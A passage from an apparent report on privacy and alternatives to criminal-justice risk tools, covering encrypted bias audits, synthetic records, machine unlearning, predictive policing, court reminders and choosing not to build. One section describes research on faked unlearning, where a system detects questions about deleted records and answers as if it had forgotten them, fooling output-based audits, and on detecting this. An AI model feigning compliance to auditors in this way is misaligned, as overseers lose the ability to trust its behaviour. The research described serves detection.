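Apple used a related method to check whether a feature that stores identity documents on a phone worked equally well for different groups. It analysed demographic data on users' own phones and added noise to the results. Users had to opt in, and Apple kept the data for 90 days. Experts consulted for *Eyes Off My Data*, Partnership on AI's report on the method, thought such protections useful but insufficient. A company can also harm people by putting them in the wrong group or using their data in ways they didn't expect. Police would find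 Apple's approach hard to copy, because Daniel's records are on police computers rather than his phone and nobody is likely to ask him to opt in.

### Checking for bias without seeing anyone's race

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) shows how a company and a regulator can together compare a model's results across groups without either learning anyone's race or ethnicity.

The method splits each secret into two random-looking numbers. Suppose 1 means a person belongs to a certain ethnic group and 0 means they don't. Daniel, whose secret is 1, picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 37, and sends it to the regulator. He sends the company 64, because 37 + 64 = 101, and the last two digits of 101 are 01. A second man, whose secret is 0, does the same with 82 and 18.

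| | Secret | Regulator receives | Company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Second man | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Total, keeping the last two digits | 1 | 19 | 82 |

The regulator learns nothing from 37, because that number was equally likely whatever Daniel's secret was. The same is true of the company's 64. But adding the two totals, 19 + 82 = 101, shows that one of the men belongs to the group, without showing which. The real system starts from the same idea but uses a far larger range of numbers and more complicated calculations.

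A full check then works as follows:

1. Each person splits their secret between the company and the regulator, and sends the regulator the other facts the model uses.
2. The company enters its model in scrambled form, so the regulator can't copy it.
3. The two computers jointly calculate how often each group receives a favourable prediction.
4. Both parties learn whether the model passed.
5. The regulator keeps a digital fingerprint of the approved model. If someone later disputes a decision, the parties can check whether the approved model would have made the same one.

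Kilbertus and colleagues tried this on COMPAS data for about 4,000 people and on 65,000 records of stops by New York police. Each check took less than a second on a laptop. Training a fair model from scratch in the same way took 7 minutes on the COMPAS data and 111 minutes on the police stops.

The encrypted method's accuracy stayed within about 4% of that of a standard method without encryption. COMPAS was the hardest case. As the researchers tightened the fairness requirement, the model tended to give everyone the same prediction, and did so sooner than the standard method. They protected seven categories at once, one of which had only ten people in the training data.

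The secrecy depends on the company and the regulator not working together, since anyone with both numbers can add them up. The regulator may also be able to guess a person's ethnicity from the other facts. The researchers say the system could hide those facts too, with about twice the computation. Their fairness test compares only how often groups receive favourable predictions, so a tool could pass and still have a higher false positive rate for one group. They expected a similar method could cover error rates, but with slower training.

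British police already record Daniel's ethnicity, so the force would probably split the data for him. That would protect him from the company and the regulator but not from the police. Having an independent laboratory examine a small sample and then delete it would be simpler and usually good enough. The encrypted check is more useful where no trusted laboratory exists, or where the company refuses to show anyone its model.

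### Synthetic records

A synthetic dataset contains invented people who fit the patterns in real records. One common way to generate it starts by counting how often facts occur together, such as age and number of earlier arrests. Software finds which facts depend most closely on one another and links them in a network. It then invents each person one fact at a time, choosing an age, then a number of arrests typical for that age, then an outcome typical for both.

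Synthetic rows are generated rather than copied, but one can still describe a real person. If the original data includes only one woman over 70 with an arson conviction, a faithful generator might produce another with the same sentence in the same town. Applying differential privacy to the original counts limits this risk. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars et al., 2026) compared generators at ε = 1, 10 and 100. At 100 the formal guarantee is practically meaningless, so an agency that advertises "differentially private" synthetic data should publish its ε.

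Andrey and colleagues explain why the invented records may be worse for some groups. A small group's counts include fewer people, so the noise added for privacy is larger relative to those counts. A generator that allows only simple connections between facts may also miss a pattern that exists in just one group. Building a separate generator for each group can capture such patterns, but leaves each generator with less training data.

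Even a perfect generator would copy the errors in the original labels. In the earlier example of two groups that offended equally but had recorded rates of 5% and 10%, an ideal synthetic dataset would show the same recorded rates. An agency could generate a million synthetic records and become very confident of a difference in offending that doesn't exist. Some generators deliberately alter such patterns to make the data fairer, but their developers first have to assume what the correct rates are.

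Synthetic records are most useful when it doesn't matter much whether their patterns match real ones. A developer can use them to test whether a case management system crashes, and a researcher can use them to write code before entering a secure environment. But an agency will usually need some real records to measure how a tool treats real people.

### Can a model forget a sealed record?

When a New York court seals an arrest, police must close the file, but a model already trained on that file does not change. Machine unlearning is meant to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the record.

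Courts didn't design their orders with model training in mind. Illinois, for example, classes non-public filings as impounded, confidential, sealed or expunged, each with its own level of access, according to *American Courtroom Data* (2025). These categories don't specify whether a model may retain what it learned from a file.

The surest method is to retrain the model without the record. A computer can retrain a risk tool with 40 weights in minutes, so an agency could do this each time the courts send a new list of sealed cases. Retraining a large language model for one defendant would be far too expensive.

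A developer can reduce the retraining needed to remove a person's data by dividing the records into 20 parts, training a model on each and combining their predictions. Removing Daniel's data then means retraining only one of the 20 models. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the records. A group with 400 people would have about 20 in each part, which could undo the benefit of adding them. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes methods that remove a record exactly as largely impractical for large models.

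Methods that need less computation adjust the existing model, for example by training it to do badly on the unwanted records or by training it further on all the others. To test such methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained models on random selections of data, applied an unlearning method to remove the selected data, and then tried to guess from the finished model which data had been selected. If the removal had been perfect, they could have done no better than guess at random.

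Two methods with mathematical guarantees did well in this test, but the popular shortcuts did badly. The results often implied an ε above 50 for the shortcuts, which is no meaningful protection. The test requires training a model many times and knowing how training began, so an outsider couldn't use it to check whether a company had kept a sealed record.

A company might also pretend to have removed data. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built a system that detects questions about particular records and answers as if the model had not been trained on them, while leaving the model unchanged. Checks based only on a model's answers accepted about 97% of these and similar fakes. Microsoft may have used a similar method to block false claims about the reporter Martin Bernklau, though its aim was to stop a harmful answer, not to fool an auditor.

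Zhou and colleagues did much better by comparing the model's internal activity before and after the supposed removal. Their check was right 94.9% of the time for requests to remove individual examples and 98.9% for requests to remove a whole category, such as every photograph of one person. It rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

These results are encouraging, but they come from image models. The main tests of individual examples also removed 10% of the data at once, whereas a sealing order usually covers one person. The checker also needs both versions of the model and the deleted examples, so somebody would have to open Daniel's sealed record to confirm that the model no longer retained it. In New York, that might require another court order.

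*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, assumes that a data owner asks for removal, a provider carries it out and an auditor verifies the result. For a sealed arrest, there is usually no auditor, and Daniel may not know that the model exists. Until that changes, an agency can do more by keeping a list of the records used to train each model and replacing its models regularly than by relying on unlearning.

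### Labels and purposes

All these methods control who can learn what about the people in the records, but they don't make an arrest better evidence of a crime. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, a model trained on encrypted arrest records will have the same bias as one trained on unencrypted records.

Some privacy safeguards make incorrect labels harder to find. A researcher with access to case files may notice that a court later overturned a conviction, as happened to Cornell McKay, but one who receives only totals with added noise or synthetic records cannot check individual cases. An agency should therefore check a sample of its labels before it restricts access to the data.

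Privacy methods also cannot determine whether anyone should build the model. Zilka and colleagues want agencies to document what a tool is for, how it will achieve that compared with other options, and how they will monitor it. An agency could encrypt all its records and still be unable to answer those questions. The group that tried to infer "criminal tendency" from old police photographs used pictures of people who had all died. Better privacy protection would therefore have changed very little, and the group would still have been building software to judge living people by their faces.

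## What can be done without collecting more about suspects and defendants?

An agency may not need the records it plans to encrypt or redact. It can often use a shorter file, analyze places instead of people, use donated records instead of ones taken under compulsion, collect data about officials instead of suspects, or offer practical help instead of making a prediction. It can also decide not to build anything. Each option has weaknesses, and some mainly shift the burden to other people.

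### Shorter scores

The Ministry of Justice's analysts cut more than 1,500 variables to 40 with little loss, and models using only two facts have roughly matched COMPAS. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, uses nine facts that courts already hold, including age, the current charge, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Its developers found that interview answers didn't improve predictions once they had those facts, so nobody has to question a defendant about his job or drug use hours after his arrest.

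In 2020 Jongbin Jung and colleagues described a way to make scores even simpler. Developers pick a few variables, fit a regression and round the weights to small whole numbers. For pretrial release, a rule that used only age and earlier missed court dates did about as well as complex models that used far more information. A judge can work out such a score on paper, and a defence lawyer can check it. In *Minding the Machines*, Adler, Antoine and Al-Saadoon cite a similar argument by two Duke University professors, who favour "glass box" models that judges and lawyers can read.

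Developers can check whether a variable is worth collecting by comparing versions of the tool trained with and without it. Suppose an agency wants to know whether to keep asking defendants how many of their friends have been arrested. It tests both versions on the same 2,000 people, none of whom were in the training data, and the versions disagree about 60 of them. The version with the question is right about 33 of the 60, and the version without it is right about 27. The question therefore adds six correct predictions in 2,000, or 0.3 percentage points.

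If the question were useless, each of the 60 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a difference of up to about 15 in either direction would be unremarkable. The real gain could still plausibly be as large as 21 people, or about one point. The agency should decide before the test how large a gain would justify asking the question. It can drop the question if it had chosen two points, but it needs a larger test if it had chosen half a point.

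Two mistakes are common when testing whether a model needs a variable. One is to delete the variable without retraining the model, which makes the variable look more useful than it is because the other weights haven't adjusted. The other is to test related variables one at a time. Age at first arrest and number of arrests overlap, so removing either may barely change the model's accuracy, while removing both lowers it substantially. Developers should also compare the errors for each group, since a variable that adds little overall may matter a lot for a small group.

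The main weakness of short scores is that they rely more heavily on the remaining information, usually criminal history, which depends partly on where police patrol. Removing a question from the model also does not protect anyone if staff keep asking it. Daniel's probation officer, for example, might still want to know about his friends for other reasons.

### Places instead of people

The crime forecasting program PredPol did not need people's names. According to Silverman's *AI and the Administration of Justice in the United States of America*, it used only the type, place and time of each crime in three years of police reports. It marked boxes 500 feet square where particular crimes were most likely. A rival, HunchLab, added data such as the weather and the locations of bars and bus stops. Another, CivicScape, left out arrests for marijuana possession because of racial disparities in those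 arrests.

A record without a name can still identify a household. If police record a domestic assault at a particular address on a particular night, the neighbours will know whom it concerns. Britain's public crime map deals with this by moving each crime to a nearby point whose surrounding area contains either at least eight addresses or none. A forecasting program could probably do the same without losing much accuracy, because it makes predictions for boxes about 150 metres wide.

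The larger problem is that an officer may stop Daniel because he is walking through one of the boxes, and he has no score of his own to correct or challenge. A study quoted by Silverman found that the areas PredPol targeted most had larger shares of Black and Latino residents than the cities as a whole, and that the areas it targeted least had larger shares of white residents. This doesn't prove the forecasts were wrong, since residents of the targeted areas may also suffer more crime. But the extra patrols affect everyone who lives there, and most of them have done nothing wrong. The feedback loops described earlier can also occur when the data contains no names.

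More than 60 American police departments were using PredPol in 2018, but support later declined. The police chief of Santa Cruz, California, had already suspended it in 2017. He thought it had led his department to over-police some neighbourhoods without building the relationships that might have helped address the causes of crime. The city banned predictive policing in 2020. Its ordinance, like those of Pittsburgh, New Orleans and Oakland, defines the technology to include forecasts about locations, so a company can't avoid these laws by leaving out names.

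PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. In 2023, The Markup compared 23,631 of its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes that people later reported, and fewer than 100 matched. The low rate is partly unsurprising, because serious crime is rare in any one small box on any one day. A fairer test would compare the forecasts with boxes chosen by an analyst or at random. Still, a hit rate below half a percent gives officers little reason to treat anyone in a box as a suspect.

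Cities can act on forecasts about places without sending police there. In 2016 New York City put extra lighting in a random selection of public housing developments, and researchers estimated that serious outdoor crime at night fell by at least 36%. The researchers used crime counts by place, as PredPol did, but adding lights doesn't involve searching anyone.

### Asking for data openly

Victim surveys can replace police records for some purposes. About 240,000 people a year answer the US National Crime Victimization Survey, which covers crimes against them, including crimes they never reported, and what they noticed about the offender. A state deciding how much to spend on services for victims may learn more from these answers than from police files. But a neighbourhood of 5,000 people would have only three or four respondents on average, and no survey can produce a risk score for an individual.

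The 401 people recruited to help test British face recognition show that police can also ask for test data. My Pictures Matter, an Australian project, asks adults for childhood photographs to use as training data for software that detects child sexual abuse material. The project belongs to the AiLECS Lab, which Monash University runs with the Australian Federal Police.

The researchers can't legally share abuse images outside law enforcement, and using them would ignore the wishes of the children in them. So they plan to combine a detector for children, trained on ordinary childhood photographs, with a detector for sexual content, trained on pornography that adults have agreed to share. A file that sets off both is probably abuse material. Rolan and Lewis (2024) acknowledge in *The perpetual twilight of records* that police will probably still need real abuse images to test and certify the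 finished tool. That matters to survivors, 13 of whom gave interviews for Monash University's *Handle with care*, a study of how the authorities treat such material.

Researchers have usually obtained children's photographs with much less care than My Pictures Matter, which asks adults for pictures of themselves as children. Rolan and Lewis list large datasets that others harvested from the web without consent. Another dataset came from Australia's passport database, where applicants had to accept secondary uses to get a passport. Donors to My Pictures Matter must be at least 18. They give an email address but no name, and describe roughly how old they were and where and when the picture was taken. The ages they give are probably more accurate than a stranger's guess. According to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse*, the university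 owns the dataset and donors may withdraw their photographs.

At least one donor has withdrawn a picture, having wrongly believed that someone else in it had agreed to its use. The team deleted that picture and kept the donor's others. The mistake was possible because the team takes a donor's word that everyone else in a picture has agreed. Withdrawal gets harder once researchers are using a fixed edition of the dataset, and a donor's email address may stop working long before the photographs go out of use.

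Progress seems to have been slow. At the launch in June 2022, The New Daily's *Childhood photos sought to help end abuse* (2022) reported a goal of at least 100,000 photographs. iTnews' *AFP, Monash Uni crowdsource images to train AI to detect child abuse* gave a deadline of six months, which would have required about 550 photographs a day. Nearly two years later, Rolan and Lewis still listed take-up and trust among the project's problems. They attribute some of the distrust to the project's connection with the police, although they have ruled out using the photographs for face recognition or in police operations.

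The dataset is likely to be missing people who have poor internet access, people who distrust the police, and people whose families owned no camera or lost their photographs, perhaps in moves between countries or foster homes. Because every donor is an adult, the dataset will also contain few pictures of anyone who is a child now. The team plans to review which groups are missing and approach communities directly.

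Donation works for ordinary childhood photographs because almost anyone can supply one. But a tool that predicts reconviction must be trained on records of people who were reconvicted, and those who agree to share their records may differ from those who refuse.

### Studying officials

In *Studying Up* (2020), Chelsea Barabas and colleagues argued that researchers should examine people with power over the criminal legal system as closely as they examine defendants. The title phrase comes from the anthropologist Laura Nader. To make their point, Barabas and colleagues built a risk assessment that estimated how likely a judge was to set unaffordable bail without due process. They meant it to provoke argument, not to be used by courts. They also described how hard it was to get data, since the institutions under study control it.

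Police departments have tried more practical versions of the idea. Many flag officers who might need training or counselling, usually with simple rules about complaints or uses of force. In 2016 researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere trained a model to predict harmful incidents, such as unjustified force, for the police department in Charlotte, North Carolina. It correctly flagged about 12% more officers than the department's existing system, with about 32% fewer false alarms. A later study of Chicago police found that even a count of an officer's past complaints predicted misconduct well enough to be worth acting on.

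These labels have familiar flaws. People who distrust the police may not complain, and an officer on a busy shift has more chances to attract complaints than one at a desk. The researchers in Chicago concluded that the predictions did not merely reflect such differences. A false alarm also does less harm here, as long as a flag leads to a conversation and not to dismissal.

Adler and colleagues suggest other ways to use AI to examine the institutions. It could look for harsher sentences for people of colour than for others convicted of similar crimes, or be used before a bail hearing to search long criminal records for signs of bad police stops. These uses need no new facts about defendants, but they do need their existing records, so the safeguards in the previous section still matter.

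California has opened a large source of data on police. Since 2019, state law has let the public see files on police shootings, serious uses of force and certain kinds of proven misconduct. In August 2025, universities and news organisations launched a free database of about 1.5 million pages from nearly 12,000 cases. The released files name the officers, but agencies must first remove home addresses, phone numbers and the identities of relatives, and must preserve the anonymity of victims, witnesses, complainants and whistleblowers.

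Redacted police files protect most of the people in them better than ordinary court records do, but not completely. People in a small town may know whom the police shot no matter what the agency blacks out. A name the agency misses is also easier to find in a searchable database than in a filing cabinet.

Officers have raised privacy objections of their own. Their unions argued that the law should not open files from before 2019, when officers could expect confidentiality, but California courts rejected that argument. Officers also fear harassment at home. In 2023 Los Angeles gave a journalist photographs of more than 9,000 officers, then sued to get them back because some of the officers worked undercover. By then an activist group had put the photographs online.

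The safety objection deserves weight, and the California law lets agencies withhold details that would put an officer in significant danger. The general objection is weaker, because the public has a stake in how an officer uses force on duty that it doesn't have in Daniel's phone calls to his mother. An officer's life off duty should get more protection. But the Chicago study found that officers at risk of misconduct on duty often had a higher risk off duty too, and a department could use this to justify watching them at home.

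A 2019 French law makes it a crime to reuse judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their decisions. This protects judges from pressure over single rulings, but it also prevents comparisons that would show whether a judge jails people far more often than colleagues with similar cases.

### Reminding people about court

Many American risk tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, and judges may jail people who score badly. A court could instead help people turn up. *The Case for Opt-Out Court Notification Systems* (2026), by the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for automatic reminders, reports a survey on why people had missed court. Of those asked, 32% had not known the date, 28% had no transport, 19% forgot and 8% were afraid of going to jail. A text message addresses not knowing the date and forgetting it, and requires only a phone number and the court date.

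*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) tested text message reminders on 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. A random half received texts seven days, three days and one day before each hearing. At the first hearing, judges issued arrest warrants for 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of clients with them. The share later jailed over a missed date was 6.6% without reminders and 5.2% with them.

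That means the office had to remind about 71 people to keep one out of jail. At roughly 60 cents per person per case, this comes to about $43, not counting the cost of setting up the system. The true figure could be anywhere from about $23 to $300, but even $300 is likely to be much less than the cost of a few nights in jail.

Results elsewhere have varied.

| Trial | People | Outcome | Rate without texts | Change with texts |
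|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 946 | Warrant | 22.5% | +1.8 points* |
| Published 2018 | 10,228 | Missed date | 13% | −2 points* |
| New York City, 2016–17 | 20,234 | Missed date or warrant | 37.9% | −9.9 points |
| Unnamed court system, 2018–19 | 30,870 | Missed first hearing | 21% | −8.2 points |
| Shasta County, 2021 | 1,096 with housing | Missed date | 49.5% | −5.3 points* |
| Santa Clara County, 2022–23 | 5,709 | Warrant | 12.1% | −2.5 points |

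*Figures from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, except the Shasta rates, which come from J-PAL. An asterisk marks a result that chance could explain by the usual standard. Changes are from unrounded rates.*

The two largest effects came from trials of minor offences. Emanuel and Ho ran the biggest of these trials, in which some defendants could also text questions to court staff. Reminders alone worked as well as reminders with that option, according to J-PAL's *Costs of Failure to Appear for Arraignment*. The trial found no clear reduction in jail bookings, so the evidence that texts keep people out of jail comes mainly from Santa Clara.

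J-PAL's *The Effect of Text Message Reminders on Failure to Appear in Court* reports that in the trial in rural Shasta County, California, texts reached only 55% of the housed defendants who should have received them, and 35% of the homeless ones. Among the 363 homeless defendants in the trial, texts had no effect, even on those who received them. Many people in local focus groups said they distrusted messages from a court. The comparison group already received automated voice messages, which may also explain why texts added less than in the cities. The researchers suggest reminding people in person at a shelter, but they could estimate the benefit only by assuming that everyone reached this way would attend.

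Transport problems are harder to fix with a message. Researchers in Seattle gave some defendants two or three months of free public transport, but the pandemic cut the trial short and left it too small to show whether this helped. Judges could also issue fewer warrants, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest, and keep them for people who are clearly unwilling to cooperate.

Reminders carry privacy risks too. In Santa Clara, 57 people opted out of the public defender's texts because the office had the wrong number, so strangers had received messages about someone else's court date. About half of the clients replied to confirm that they would attend, and judges issued warrants for 2.9% of them, compared with 16.8% of those who didn't confirm. A court might be tempted to treat a missing reply as a risk factor, which would punish people with broken phones and discourage others from signing up.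 A rule against using replies in custody decisions would prevent this.

### Deciding not to build

The Partnership on AI recommends comparing a risk assessment tool with other reforms, not just with what judges do now. Its members widely considered this the right standard where legislators and courts are free to apply it. A tool that predicts missed court dates slightly better than judges do might still be a worse use of money and data than sending defendants reminders.

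Not building is a reasonable choice under any of these conditions:

- nobody can measure the outcome well enough to find out whether the tool works
- the tool would do something wrong even if it predicted perfectly, such as punishing people for what they might do
- another reform would bring most of the benefit with less intrusion
- the agency couldn't notice that the tool was failing, or couldn't switch it off.

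An agency should normally end a project if the outcome can't be measured or the aim is unacceptable. Poor monitoring is a reason to wait, because the agency can improve it. In Bristol, reviewers couldn't find the source code of models that scored children. A council in that position should fix its record-keeping before it builds anything else.

Refusing some uses of risk scores need not mean refusing all of them. Almost all the experts the Partnership on AI consulted thought that current tools were not ready to help keep people in jail without an individual hearing, though they disagreed about whether better tools ever could be. But the organisation thought it might be reasonable to use a score to *release* more people automatically and give everyone else a hearing. Someone released by mistake could still harm a victim, but a score alone could not keep a defendant in jail.

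The strongest reply is that refusing a tool leaves the decision to people, who can also be biased. In 2018, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City cases that an algorithm's ranking could reduce pretrial jailing by up to 42% without increasing missed court dates. Jung and colleagues also found that their two-fact rule would do better than judges. A tool is also easier to examine, because an auditor can change a defendant's age and run the tool again but can't ask a judge to decide the same case afresh.

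Those gains were simulated, and judges don't have to follow a score. Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. The economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases there and found only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose, and racial disparities in detention didn't change. The tool was fairly cheap to adopt, but it produced little of the improvement predicted in simulations like Kleinberg's.

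Courts can also audit human decisions. Many assign bail hearings by rota, so over a year each judge sees a similar mix of people. If one judge jails 20% of them and another 45%, differences between the defendants can't explain most of the gap. Courts already have the records needed to check this, and a court that turns down a risk tool because it might be biased should be willing to publish those records for each judge. Such a court also needs a rule on general-purpose chatbots, because a clerk who pastes Daniel's file into one and asks whether he is dangerous has introduced a risk assessment that nobody chose, tested or recorded.
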